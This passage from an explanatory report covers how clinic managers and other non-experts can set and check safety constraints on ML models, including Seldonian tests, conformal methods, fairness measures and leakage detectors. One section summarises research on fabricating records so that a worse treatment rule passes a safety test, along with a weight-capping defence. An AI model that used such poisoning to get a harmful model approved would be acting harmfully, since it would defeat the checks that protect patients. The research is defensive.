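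A clinic manager can judge whether older patients could come to send 60% of the messages, probably better than any designer can. But the manager has to think of age as what might change. The calculation also assumes that the rates *within* each group stay at 4% and 16%. If the clinic moves from email to an app and older patients start writing shorter messages, the 16% may rise, and testing a range of age mixes doesn't account for that. A drift monitor, which compares incoming data with a reference sample, might detect the change afterwards.

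### Bad records in the test data

The held-back data can also be wrong from the start. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) calculates how many false records it takes to get a harmful result through a safety test.

Ozisik and Thomas studied problems like the insulin experiment, where the algorithm has to estimate how new settings would do from records collected under the current ones. It does this by giving a record more weight, sometimes much more, if the new settings would have been more likely than the current ones to produce it. Ozisik and Thomas took 1,500 genuine records from a simulation and a new treatment rule that was worse than the current one. They then added fabricated records, each with the largest possible weight and a perfect outcome.

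With standard weighting, the test approved the worse rule after 49 fabricated records, 3.2% of the total. With a variant that usually estimates performance more accurately and needs less data, one fabricated record was enough. The counts were the same in a simple navigation game. In both cases, the chance of approval jumped from about 0% to about 100% at that count.

This matters even if nobody attacks the clinic. Ozisik and Thomas point out that 49 records could be a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings. An accidental fault would rarely produce the worst possible records, though, so it would usually take more of them to do the same damage. Plain counting is also much less sensitive to bad records than reweighting. One mislabelled message among the clinic's 400 changes the observed error rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

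Their defence, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights so that no record can count for too much. The user has to supply two numbers: an upper limit on how many records are false, and how far those records may push up the estimate of the new rule's performance. In the diabetes simulation, setting the second number to 0.01 raised the number of fabricated records needed to defeat the more accurate variant from one to 65. With the second number at 1, a single record was again enough. The experiments set the first number to the true number of fabricated records, which a clinic would not know but could estimate by checking a sample of its records by hand. The second number is about as hard for a non-expert to choose as λ, and Ozisik and Thomas concede that picking a meaningful value may be difficult.

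### Rerunning until something passes

A manager who gets "no solution found" will very probably change something and try again. Every try gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing, and each try uses fresh data, the chance that at least one of 20 tries passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The guarantee limits the chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit to 5% per try, but the actual chance depends on the test. With 400 urgent messages, Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that the chance stays below 0.2% even over 20 tries. The t-test passes a model just over the limit about 7.5% of the time, so the chance of at least one pass in 20 tries is 79%.

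The standard fix is to divide δ by the number of tries. With δ at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each test, the chance that a violating model passes any of the 20 tests is again at most 5%. In Hoeffding's formula, ln(1/δ) rises from 3.00 to 5.99, so the clinic needs about 1,870 urgent messages instead of 940 to confirm a model with an observed error rate of 6% against the 10% limit. The number of messages needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tries, so a thousand tries would require about 3,100.

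Adjusting δ for the number of tries is less of a problem than knowing that it needs adjusting. Tries count even if the manager threw the results away or a colleague ran them last month. Software could count the tries and adjust δ automatically, so the user would not have to know why the adjustment is needed.

Few clinics have fresh data for every try, so most would reuse the same held-back messages. Dividing δ still works if the manager fixes all 20 models before seeing any results. It stops working if the manager reads the messages a model got wrong and adjusts it until it gets them right, because those messages have then become training data. This creates a problem for software that explains its failures. A bare "no solution found" is unhelpful, but it reveals much less about the held-back data than a list of errors would.

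The same bias appears when someone tests many models and keeps the best. Suppose 20 models all have a true error rate of 11%, and the clinic tests each on a different set of 400 urgent messages. The best of them will typically show a rate of about 8% by luck. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this under its older name, the *optimizer's curse*, which is the tendency to select an option whose estimate is too favourable. Some of the non-experts in Yang and colleagues' survey tried every algorithm they could think of, which makes this bias likely.

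### Guarantees for a model that someone else trained

A Seldonian algorithm chooses the model itself, but many deployers buy a finished model and can't retrain it. They can use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that needs only the model's scores and some *calibration data*, which are cases with known answers that the supplier did not use in training.

Suppose the clinic buys a model that sends each message to one of four desks: nurse, doctor, pharmacy or accounts. For each message, the model gives every desk a probability. The manager wants a shortlist that contains the right desk 90% of the time.

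1. The manager takes 19 past messages and notes the right desk for each.
2. For each message, the software calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right desk. A score near 0 means that the model was confident and correct.
3. It sorts the 19 scores and picks the 18th from the bottom, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Say the three highest scores are 0.62, 0.75 and 0.91. The 18th is then 0.75.
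4. For a new message, it lists every desk with an error score of at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives the nurse 55%, the doctor 30%, the pharmacy 10% and accounts 5%, the shortlist is nurse and doctor.

If the new message comes from the same population as the other 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the order. The right desk is on the shortlist in 18 of those 20 places, or 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces long shortlists.

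*Conformal risk control* extends the idea from shortlists to other kinds of error. Suppose the bought model gives each message an urgency score and the clinic has to pick a cut-off, below which messages can wait. A lower cut-off misses fewer urgent messages and gives the nurse more to read today. The software picks the highest cut-off for which

(urgent messages missed + 1) / (urgent messages checked + 1) ≤ 10%.

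The extra 1 on top assumes the worst about the next message. With 400 urgent messages, the cut-off may miss 39 of them. That is far more generous than a safety test:

| Method, with 400 urgent messages | Most the model may miss | What the clinic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, δ = 0.05 | 15 | At most a 5% chance that the true rate is above 10% |
| Exact binomial, δ = 0.05 | 29 | At most a 5% chance that the true rate is above 10% |
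| Conformal risk control | 39 | A true rate of at most 10% on average across clinics |

The conformal method gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average miss rate across clinics. If many clinics followed this procedure, almost half would have a true miss rate above 10%. With 400 messages, most clinics would be within three percentage points of the limit, which the manager might accept. A clinic with nine urgent messages could also use the method, as long as the cut-off missed none of them. About 13% of such clinics would then miss more than 20% of urgent messages, and their software would still report the same 10% guarantee.

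The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. A shortlist that is right 90% of the time overall can be right 92% of the time for group A and 80% for group B. Like the safety test's guarantee, the guarantee of conformal methods lapses when the population changes.

Conformal risk control needs errors that never rise as the setting gets more cautious. Missed urgent messages meet this condition, but the *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged messages that were not urgent, can go up or down as the cut-off moves. Prinster and colleagues extend the method to such cases by starting at the safest setting and moving towards riskier ones until the estimated error first exceeds the limit. They tested this on medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Another model split the answers into separate claims, and the method removed those with low confidence scores. The share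 of remaining claims that were false stayed at or below every limit tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two more cautious alternatives.

### Holding a new model close to an old one

The main proposal in *Conformal Policy Control* is for a deployer who has an old model with an acceptable error rate and a new one that is better but untested. Here a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

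Suppose the clinic's old model answers patients' questions cautiously 90% of the time and gives specific advice 10% of the time. The cautious answers are harmful in 2% of cases and the specific ones in 20%, so 3.8% of all its answers are harmful. The new model gives specific advice 70% of the time. If each kind of answer is harmful as often as it was with the old model, 14.6% of the new model's answers would be harmful, which is above a 10% limit.

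The method caps how much more likely the new model may be than the old one to give any particular answer. With a cap of 2, specific advice gets a weight of at most 2 × 10% = 20%, while cautious answers keep the new model's 30%. Rescaling these weights to add up to 100% gives 40% specific advice and 60% cautious answers, with a harm rate of 9.2%. The capped model meets the limit and still gives specific advice four times as often as the old one.

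In practice nobody knows the 2% and the 20%, so the software estimates harm by reweighting the old model's record of harmful and harmless answers, as in Ozisik and Thomas's insulin problem. It starts with a cap so low that the capped model behaves almost like the old model, then raises the cap step by step. At each step it estimates the harm as if the next case were the worst possible, and it keeps the last cap before the estimate exceeds the limit. In use, the system drafts answers and discards some at random so that the remaining ones follow the capped probabilities. This takes computing time but no retraining. The user enters the 10% limit and never sees the cap, an advantage that Thomas and colleagues claimed for constraints over λ.

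Prinster and colleagues compare their guarantee with the Seldonian one. A Seldonian algorithm limits the probability that the deployed model breaks the constraint, while theirs limits the expected harm. The Seldonian guarantee is more conservative and protects better against the worst outcomes, while theirs usually leaves less of the permitted risk unused but allows occasional violations. They don't consider either better in general. For a clinic that will install one model once, the Seldonian guarantee seems closer to what the manager wants to know, because the manager can't average over clinics. An organisation that recalibrates every week benefits more from a limit on expected harm.

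They also say that a Seldonian algorithm can only certify its own solution, whereas their method can make somebody else's unsafe model safe to use. The first claim is slightly too strong, because a deployer can run a safety test on any finished model using held-back data and reject the model if it fails. But the test can't make a rejected model acceptable, so the newer method has a real advantage there.

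The experiments don't closely resemble clinical use. In one, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a molecule-design problem. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible; the method kept that share near the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% limit is sensible when infeasible molecules are simply discarded, but these results don't show much about how much useful freedom a model would have under a 1% limit.

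The guarantee also requires that the old model's harm rate already be within the limit and that the questions people ask don't change. The software needs the probability that each model gives to each answer, so a deployer who sees only the text of a commercial chatbot can't use it. The exact weights take too long to calculate, so the software estimates them, but the proof covers only exact ones. Even with exact weights, the average harm can exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much one record can change the cap.

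### Whether users know what they have been promised

Prinster and colleagues cite three studies in which prediction sets, such as the shortlist of desks, helped people make decisions. They also see a persistent gap between progress on conformal methods and the methods' practical impact, and suspect it exists because people rarely want a prediction for its own sake.

A receptionist can use a shortlist to send messages to the right desk faster without knowing what the guaranteed 90% refers to, but the manager who decides whether to rely on the system does need to know. A manager who thinks the 90% applies to each message, or to each group of patients, will overestimate the shortlist's reliability most where it is weakest. One useful test would be to ask managers how many of the next 100 messages from older patients they expect the system to get wrong, and then ask again after telling them that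 the clinic has taken over another practice.

### What a deployer does with "no solution found"

Conformal methods can usually fall back on a more cautious setting, but a Seldonian algorithm may return no model, which is a problem if the manager has promised a working system by a set date. The earlier model made 24 errors in 400 urgent messages, which gives a Hoeffding upper bound of 12.1% on its error rate.

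The safest response is to keep the nurse reading every message and use the model only to decide the order, but this loses most of the saving in staff time. An urgent message that the model misjudges would wait longer, but somebody would still read it. The manager could also collect more messages, though even with 940, a model with a true error rate of 6% would fail the check about half the time.

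A statistician would switch to the exact binomial test. The model passes it with the same 24 errors, even if the statistician halves δ to account for running two tests. This is the best solution because it requires nothing extra and leaves the limit unchanged, but a non-expert is unlikely to know that the exact test exists.

The manager can also raise the limit to 12.5%, and the model passes. This is statistically valid because the bound of 12.1% holds with 95% confidence whatever the limit was, and it is honest if the manager openly decides that 12.5% is acceptable. Raising δ is worse, because any model with an observed rate below the limit will pass at *some* δ. The same model passes the original 10% limit at a δ of 0.28, but a δ chosen this way gives no guarantee.

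Deployers have an incentive to loosen a limit because a delay hurts them, while a looser limit mostly harms the patients whose urgent messages wait, and those patients will not know that anyone changed it. Software can add to the pressure. *Solver could not find a feasible solution*, a help page for an optimisation program, mentions that relaxing a probability requirement to 90%, for example, may produce a solution. The page also tells users to look for conflicting constraints first, and the program has a report that helps to find them. A Seldonian tool would do better to offer similar help than to say only that it found no solution, and a report on conflicts between constraints need not reveal which held-back cases the model got wrong.

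Users would feel much less pressure if they knew beforehand what to expect. *Plotting*, a page from UMass Amherst's tutorial on these algorithms, suggests finding out how much data an algorithm needs before it returns solutions frequently. For the clinic, a short calculation is enough to show that, with 400 urgent messages, a model with a true error rate of 6% will pass the Hoeffding test about 3% of the time. The manager could have seen this before the first run, when there was still time to collect messages or choose another test, and no promising model to be disappointed about.

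## How a non-expert can say what counts as harm

A safety test enforces whatever limit the user states, even a badly chosen one. Suppose the clinic's model puts 24 of 400 urgent messages in the "can wait" pile, a rate of 6%, and the manager's limit is 10%. If 20 of the 400 messages are about chest pain and 8 of those are among the 24 errors, the model meets the limit while missing 40% of the messages that would probably worry the manager most.

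The manager could state what counts as harm in several ways, which require different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | Example from the clinic | What the manager must know | What happens if the manager is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling past cases | Marks old messages "today" or "can wait" | How to judge a single message | The model learns the mistakes, and harms missing from the records stay unstated |
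| Typing an expression over error rates | At most 10% of urgent messages in the wrong pile | Which rate measures the harm | The guarantee covers the wrong quantity |
| Building rules from menus | "Today" if the patient is over 70 and mentions pain | Which features mark a dangerous case, and how "and" and "or" combine | One bad rule mishandles every message it covers |
| Choosing test cases | Picks 30 messages that the model must get right | Which cases matter, including unusual ones | The model passes and fails on kinds of message nobody picked |
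| Writing in plain language | "Treat possible emergencies as urgent" | How to put the judgement into words, and how the model will read them | The model applies a different meaning |

### Judging cases one at a time

Labelling looks like the easiest method because the user only has to judge whether a case is acceptable. In *Let's Keep It Safe*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) tested whether untrained people could do this well enough to protect children who play Riddle Books, an online game in which players draw diagrams of mathematical word problems and can ask for hints. Education experts had written about 100 new hints, each for one situation in which players got stuck. The game's researchers first showed each hint only in that situation, but this worked poorly, probably because it was too restrictive. They planned to let an AI system learn where else each hint helps, but a system with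 complete freedom might give a child false information.

About 540 situations produced some 54,000 combinations of hint and situation to allow or forbid. Mandel and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to look at a child's diagram and a hint and say whether the hint applied. They mainly measured *precision*, the share of "yes" answers that were right, because a wrong "yes" could mislead a child, which is worse than leaving a useful hint unused.

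| Experiment | Design | Precision | "Yes" answers | Workers who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short tutorial | 27% | 37 | 5 |
| 1 | Extra tutorials | 25% | 28 | 6 |
| 1 | Trick hints | 61% | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | Trick hints | 30% | 23 | 14 |
| 2 | Trick hints, reason for each "yes" | 87% | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | Trick hints, reason for each "yes" | 73% | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | Trick hints, reason for every answer | 45% | 37 | 17 |
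| 4 | Trick hints | 24% | 269 | 26 |
| 4 | Rules built from menus | 41% | 1,246 | 7 |

At baseline, almost three quarters of the "yes" answers were wrong, and nearly three times as much training made no difference. Mandel and colleagues discarded the work of people who accepted trick hints, which were messages that could not suit any diagram, such as one congratulating the worker on nearly finishing the job. This seemed to help in the first experiment, but the same design did much worse in the second and fourth. The 61% comes from only nine answers, and no whole number out of nine gives 61%, so one answer may have been counted as half right.

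The most useful change was to require a written reason of at least eight words for a "yes" and none for a "no". In the second experiment, this raised precision, the share of "yes" answers that were correct, from 7 out of 23 to 13 out of 15. It also made "no" the easier answer, which suits a task where a wrong "yes" does the damage. In the third experiment, where each group gave roughly 110 answers, workers who had to justify only a "yes" allowed 8 suitable hints and 3 unsuitable ones. Those who had to justify every answer allowed about 17 suitable hints and 20 unsuitable ones. The gap in precision could be due to chance, but the drop in the number of "yes" answers almost certainly isn't.

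These samples are very small, and the significance tests seem to treat answers as independent, although many came from the same few workers. The paper's first author alone judged which answers were right, without seeing which design had produced them. Mandel and colleagues called the resulting constraints "not quite ready for direct deployment" and suggested that experts confirm them. Even at 87%, about one permitted hint in eight would be wrong. A clinic manager knows the subject and has more at stake than an online worker, so might do much better. Still, asking people for a reason before they give an answer that could hurt someone takes little effort and is probably worth copying.

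Labels may also miss harm that comes later. In a follow-up study, *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2020), 299 online workers judged whether particular moves were safe for a simulated car. Nearly everyone rejected a move onto a one-way road that ended in a roadblock. When the road instead led to a square where every direction hit a roadblock, so that the crash came one decision later, at most 6% of any group were misled. When the crash was still certain but two decisions away, 40% to 51% of each group called the move safe. More than half of participants also rejected a move with only a 1.2% chance of a crash, and somewhat more rejected one with a 25% chance. They may not have worked out the odds, but even if they had, a label of "safe" or "unsafe" could not record how much risk they would accept.

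### Building rules from menus

Labelling 54,000 combinations is slow, so Mandel and colleagues also built an interface for writing rules without programming. The worker sees one hint and uses menus to complete a sentence that begins "The action applies to". The menus offer eight properties of a diagram, which the worker can join with "and" and "or". The screen then shows example diagrams that the rule includes and excludes, so the worker can notice a mistake without reasoning about all 540 situations.

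Each method cost about $109, and rules permitted 1,246 combinations while case-by-case answers permitted 269. Judging by the samples that the first author checked, roughly 735 of the permissions from rules were wrong, compared with roughly 205 from case-by-case answers. Precision was better with rules, but a single mistaken rule can wrongly permit a hint in many situations. The comparison doesn't show that rules are more precise than careful labelling. Only seven workers wrote the rules that counted, and workers chose which job to take, so those who took the harder one may have been more careful. The comparison also left out the best version of the case-by-case task, which required workers to give a reason.

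Mandel and colleagues proved that the menus can express every logical combination of the eight properties. But the designer chose those properties, and many situations in the game depended on something else, such as the exact position of a bar in the diagram. Similarly, a clinic manager cannot write a rule about chest pain if the menu offers only age and type of appointment. In their later paper, Mandel and colleagues sensibly suggest that if no available rule fits, the user should forbid the action everywhere and then allow it case by case.

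Labels and menu rules of this kind forbid particular actions, whereas a Seldonian constraint limits outcomes, so its user need not know what causes the harm. Mandel and colleagues object that a system may produce harmful outcomes while it is still learning the effects of new actions, so the approach is unsuitable for preventing harm that must never happen. This objection is strong when insulin settings are tried out on patients, but much weaker for the clinic's message sorter, which can learn from old messages.

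### Choosing a measure of harm

Stanford News (2019) described the Seldonian method as translating a fuzzy goal, such as avoiding gender bias, into precise mathematical criteria, but in practice the user has to do much of the translating. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed more than fifty measures of fairness, many of them incompatible. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109. An obvious objection to user-written constraints is that an untrained user can hardly know which measure is right.

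A hiring policy can treat men and women equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. If the employer makes offers to 30 qualified people from each group, men and women have the same 30% chance of an offer, but every qualified woman gets one and only half of the qualified men do. If the employer instead makes offers to half of the qualified people in each group, 30 men and 15 women get one, so a woman's overall chance is half a man's.

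Mathematics can't settle which measure is fairer. The answer may depend on whether "qualified" in the records means that somebody passed an exam or that a former manager liked them. A personnel manager is more likely to know this than the algorithm's designer, so people who know the work are in the best position to recognise the harm. But they also need to understand what each measure would do, and experiments suggest they might not.

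Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, explained fairness rules for hiring to members of the US public and then tested their understanding. In the first survey, 147 people had to apply a simple rule: men and women should receive offers in proportion to their numbers among the applicants. They answered 6.2 of 9 questions correctly on average. The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four rules. The average score was 53%, which is not far above guessing because most of the questions had only two possible answers.

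People scored lowest on the rule about false negatives, which required employers to turn down qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. They scored about 11 percentage points lower than on the simple rule. Several participants did not see why an employer would turn down qualified people at all. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test worked badly for this rule, and Saha and colleagues kept only four of the nine questions. The clinic's limit on missed urgent messages is also a limit on false negatives, but "urgent messages we missed" may be easier to grasp because everybody can see why it matters.

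In the second survey, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores. People who scored lower also disliked the rule slightly less. A manager who feels comfortable with a ready-made constraint may therefore not have understood it.

Verheyden and colleagues found a similar gap among people closer to the problem, 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. They tested a dashboard, designed with human-resources specialists, that used four measures and a combined score to show how fairly a program suggested vacancies to invented candidates. The median score on a test of understanding was 40% before participants did tasks with the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Those who already knew something about fairness measures felt that they understood the dashboard better, but they scored hardly any higher on the test.

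Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute they had chosen. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". The time people spent on the task predicted who succeeded, but their test scores did not. The dashboard displayed the worst results prominently, so participants could find them without knowing what the numbers meant. Human-resources employees did no better than job seekers, but this is only weak evidence that their experience doesn't help, because the candidates were invented and most of the test was about the dashboard's combined score.

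So the participants could often find a harm shown on the screen, which is easier than choosing the right formula for it. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short quizzes inside such tools, for example on whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. A tool for writing constraints could also show the employer that one rule leads to offers for 30 women and the other to offers for 15.

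People without training have preferences that ready-made measures leave out. Luo and colleagues asked 26 such people to decide what fairness should mean for a credit-rating model. The participants considered far more characteristics than the law protects, chose different measures for different characteristics, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some wanted to design their own measures. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 participants did not agree on a measure or even a category of measures, and only two favoured comparing whole groups, which is what all five definitions in Thomas and colleagues' experiment on student grades do.

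Disagreement of this kind is a problem even if every participant understands every measure, because the manager who enters the constraint decides for applicants or patients who might have chosen differently. The domain expert may understand the harm better than the designer does, but the people affected may understand it better than either.

### Choosing test cases before training

Yang and colleagues proposed a method that avoids formulas, which they called *test-driven machine teaching*. It borrows from a practice in software development, where programmers write down what a program should do in particular cases before they write the program. Their design works as follows:

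1. The tool shows the user the data and requires them to pick test cases, with the right answer for each, before any training.
2. It warns the user if the selection is lopsided. Non-experts tend to pick only positive examples, such as urgent messages, so the tool asks for some that can wait.
3. It recommends features and learning algorithms that suit the data and the test cases, and points out serious flaws in the data.
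4. After training, it shows the model's prediction for every test case, so the user does not judge the model by percentage accuracy alone.
5. It suggests what to change, and the user improves the model until it passes.

Picking cases suits the non-experts in the study, who often began without a clear goal and thought of a model as something that turns inputs into outputs. It makes them look at the data and decide what they want. A manager who includes three messages about chest pain will see at once if the model gets them wrong, even when its overall error rate is low.

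Yang and colleagues presented this as a design concept and left its evaluation to future research, so their paper contains no evidence that it leads to better models. Hand-picked test cases also can't establish a model's error rate, because people may pick cases that are memorable or easy. If a model gets 30 randomly chosen urgent messages right, the manager can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of such messages, but 30 hand-picked messages don't justify that conclusion. The manager would need hand-picked cases to check for the errors that matter most and a separate random sample to estimate the error rate.

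### Writing rules in plain language

A user can describe to a language model what is harmful, as Lavingia did when he told one which contracts were "munchable". *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared such instructions, or *prompts*, with labelling and with keyword rules. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. They imagined they had posted videos about gun control and wanted to remove unwanted comments. Each first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" to record their own preferences, then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each method.

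Prompts worked best overall. They caught a share of the comments participants wanted to remove that was 23 percentage points higher than with keyword rules and about 20 points higher than with labelling. Their precision was similar to that of the rules. Accuracy hardly differed between the three methods, so anyone who looked only at accuracy, as most of the non-experts in Yang and colleagues' study did, would have missed the advantage of prompts.

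Participants got most of this benefit within five minutes, and then progress stalled. They found it hard to explain the difference between a mild insult and a serious attack, or between a threat and a harmless use of the word "shoot". One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best" for no reason the participant could see. Another kept a comment that the participant had pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove. Many people eventually added examples or lists of forbidden words, which amounts to labelling and rule-writing inside a prompt. Earlier studies that Wang and colleagues summarise found much the same with chatbots. Users often got about 80% of what they wanted but found the rest very hard, and they tended to experiment unsystematically.

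The experiment used a GPT-4 model from 2023, and today's models probably misread far fewer instructions. But part of the difficulty was that participants disagreed with each other. For half of the comments, no more than 75% of participants agreed on whether to keep or remove the comment. Even a better model can't tell from the word "offensive" which of these comments its user wants removed.

Participants had no clear favourite among the methods. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but not describe it, keyword rules easiest for a specific topic, and prompts easiest for a general preference they could already put into words. A clinic manager will probably face all three situations at different times, so it makes sense to combine the methods. The manager could label 100 old messages, write an instruction, and look at every message where the model's answer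 differs from the label. Some differences will come from poor wording and others from careless labels. After correcting both, the manager should test the instruction on messages that were not used to write it.

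## Automatic checks of data and code

A manager can state a sensible limit and still get a useless model because a column in the records is broken or the program has mixed test data into the training data. Software can check for such faults before anyone relies on the model. These checks are based only on what sound data and correct code usually look like, so they work without the manager's definition of harm.

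### Comparing new records with old ones

*Data validation* means checking that records have the expected form. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ are free libraries for this. They differ in detail, but the basic procedure is similar:

1. The software summarises each column of a data set that the user trusts: what type of value it holds, how often values are missing and which values occur.
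2. It turns the summary into a *schema*, a list of rules for the columns. For the clinic's records of operations, the rules might be "age is a whole number from 0 to 97", "type of operation is one of these 14" and "infection is yes or no".
3. It compares each new batch of records with the schema and lists the differences.

Suppose the clinic changes its booking system. The new export has no column for diabetes, gives one patient's age as 430 and lists one week's patients twice. The schema catches the first two faults, and a count of identical rows catches the third. Without these checks, the model might still return a prediction for every patient, and nobody would notice the faults. Duplicates also make test results less reliable, because a model can memorise a record in the training data and then correctly predict the outcome for its copy in the test data.

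An inferred schema copies any faults in the data it came from. If receptionists used to enter −1 for an unknown age, the schema will allow −1. If the data included nobody as old as 98, the first 98-year-old patient will cause a false alarm. Somebody therefore has to read and correct the rules. The clinic manager is well qualified to do this, because recognizing that an age of −1 is impossible takes no knowledge of the model. Values that are wrong but possible are harder to catch. For example, a weight of 150 passes even if somebody entered it in pounds and the column is in kilograms.

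### Faults that single values do not reveal

*A machine learning safety net* presents an early version of redflag, a small library by the geoscience company Agile Scientific. It is for users of scikit-learn, a popular free Python library for building models. The user adds redflag to the chain of steps that prepares the data and trains the model, and redflag warns if, for example, one outcome is much rarer than another, neighbouring records resemble each other, or new data differ from the training data. In one demonstration, the test data contained a column that the programmer had not scaled. Redflag's measure of the distance between data sets was between 16 and 64 for that column and below 0.06 for the others.

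The company compares these detectors to smoke alarms. They never change the data or stop the program. The programmer decides how to respond to a warning, which suits programmers who know what to do. The clinic has 1,900 operations without an infection and 100 with one, so redflag would presumably warn that the outcomes are unbalanced. A good response is to stop judging the model by its accuracy. But a manager who takes the warning literally might delete the records of 1,800 uninfected patients to balance the outcomes, and the new model would then greatly overestimate everybody's risk.

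Redflag checks for a fixed list of problems. Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, describe software that works out its own rules about how columns relate to each other. Their main example is a model that predicts flight delays. These are five of the flights, with the last column worked out from the others:

| Departure | Arrival | Duration (minutes) | Arrival − departure − duration |
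|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | +5 |
| 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

A schema would accept the last row because each of its values is possible. But the final column is always close to zero for the four daytime flights, and a model trained only on such flights may depend on that. The software looks for weighted sums of the numerical columns that hardly vary in the training data, uses them as *conformance constraints*, and raises an alarm when a new record breaks them.

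Fariha and colleagues trained a simple model to predict flight delays, using only daytime flights. Its average error was about 19 minutes on other daytime flights and 81 minutes on overnight ones. The overnight flights also broke the constraints far more, although the software had no access to the model or the actual delays. In a sample of 1,000 flights, all those that broke the constraints badly had large prediction errors, but a few flights with large errors were not flagged.

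The experiment was an easy case because the researchers had deliberately left overnight flights out of the training data. Still, nobody had to tell the software about overnight flights, which is an advantage over checking for a list of known mistakes. The published version finds only relations that a weighted sum can express. It can also raise false alarms about relations that the model ignores. Fariha and colleagues accept these false alarms because the software is meant to work without access to the model.

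### How a leakage detector works

Leakage can come from the code as well as from the records. This Python program for the clinic's infection model contains an example:

```python
X_scaled = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_scaled, y)
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
print(model.score(X_test, y_test))
```

`X` holds the facts about each patient and `y` records who got an infection. The first line rescales every column using its average and spread, so that age in years and weight in kilograms are on a similar scale. The second line splits the records into training and test data, the third trains a model and the fourth prints its accuracy. The averages in the first line mistakenly include patients who later become test data. The program should split the records first, calculate the averages from the training data alone,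 and use them to rescale both parts.

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a detector that finds this by *static analysis*, which means examining code without running it. On the four lines above, it would work roughly like this:

1. It notes which data come from which. `X_scaled` comes from `X`, and both `X_train` and `X_test` come from `X_scaled`.
2. It checks whether each operation treats records separately or combines them. Replacing a missing value with zero affects one record, whereas an average combines many. The researchers had labelled the functions of popular libraries by hand, so the detector has the first line listed as one that combines records.
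3. It finds where the program trains and evaluates the model, here the calls to `fit` in the third line and `score` in the fourth.
4. It follows the training data back to their origin. They depend on a calculation that included the future test records, so the detector reports leakage.

The detector also reports programs that train a model directly on test records and programs that use the same test data repeatedly. Detecting the second pattern involves some guesswork, because code that chooses between models looks the same as code that runs a final test. The detector assumes that any data used in more than one evaluation were used to choose between models, and it warns if no data are left for a final test.

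The researchers tested the detector on 100 randomly chosen notebooks, and it could process 94 of them. A *notebook* is a document in which people write code in separate cells and run them one at a time. Of the detector's 41 warnings, 40 were right, a precision of 97.6%. It missed 19 problems, so its *recall*, the share of real problems it found, was 67.8%. People also find these problems hard to spot. The researchers had to correct their own labels for seven notebooks, and in a larger collection the calculation that leaked was on average 293 lines away from the training step.

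Some kinds of leakage leave no trace in the code. If the clinic manager reruns a cell 20 times, changing a setting each time, the notebook still contains only one evaluation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) states that running cells in the wrong order can also cause leakage.

The most important leak that the detector misses is a column that somebody filled in after the outcome, such as the clinic's column for antibiotics. It misses this leak because nothing in the code shows when the doctor prescribed the drug. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues left such cases out because detecting them requires understanding what the data mean. They also left out cases where related records, such as several visits by the same patient, are wrongly split between training and test data. Software could flag any column that predicts the outcome almost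 perfectly on its own, but it can't tell a leak from a very good predictor. The manager can tell them apart if the software displays the question "Will you know this on the day of the operation?" for each column.

### How common leakage is and how much it matters

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues ran their detector on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub projects created in September 2021. It reported leakage in 29.6% of all the notebooks, 33% of those that looked like coursework and 16% of tutorials. The true overall share is probably higher, since the detector misses about a third of cases. The researchers found leakage in 40% of the 100 notebooks they checked by hand. Since some tutorials contain leakage, non-experts who adapt a tutorial script may copy the mistake.

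Published researchers make these mistakes too. In Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a running list of reviews that found leakage. An earlier version counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By the May 2024 update, the count had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, and papers from 2026 still cite that number. In four studies that predicted civil wars, complex models seemed to beat an old statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

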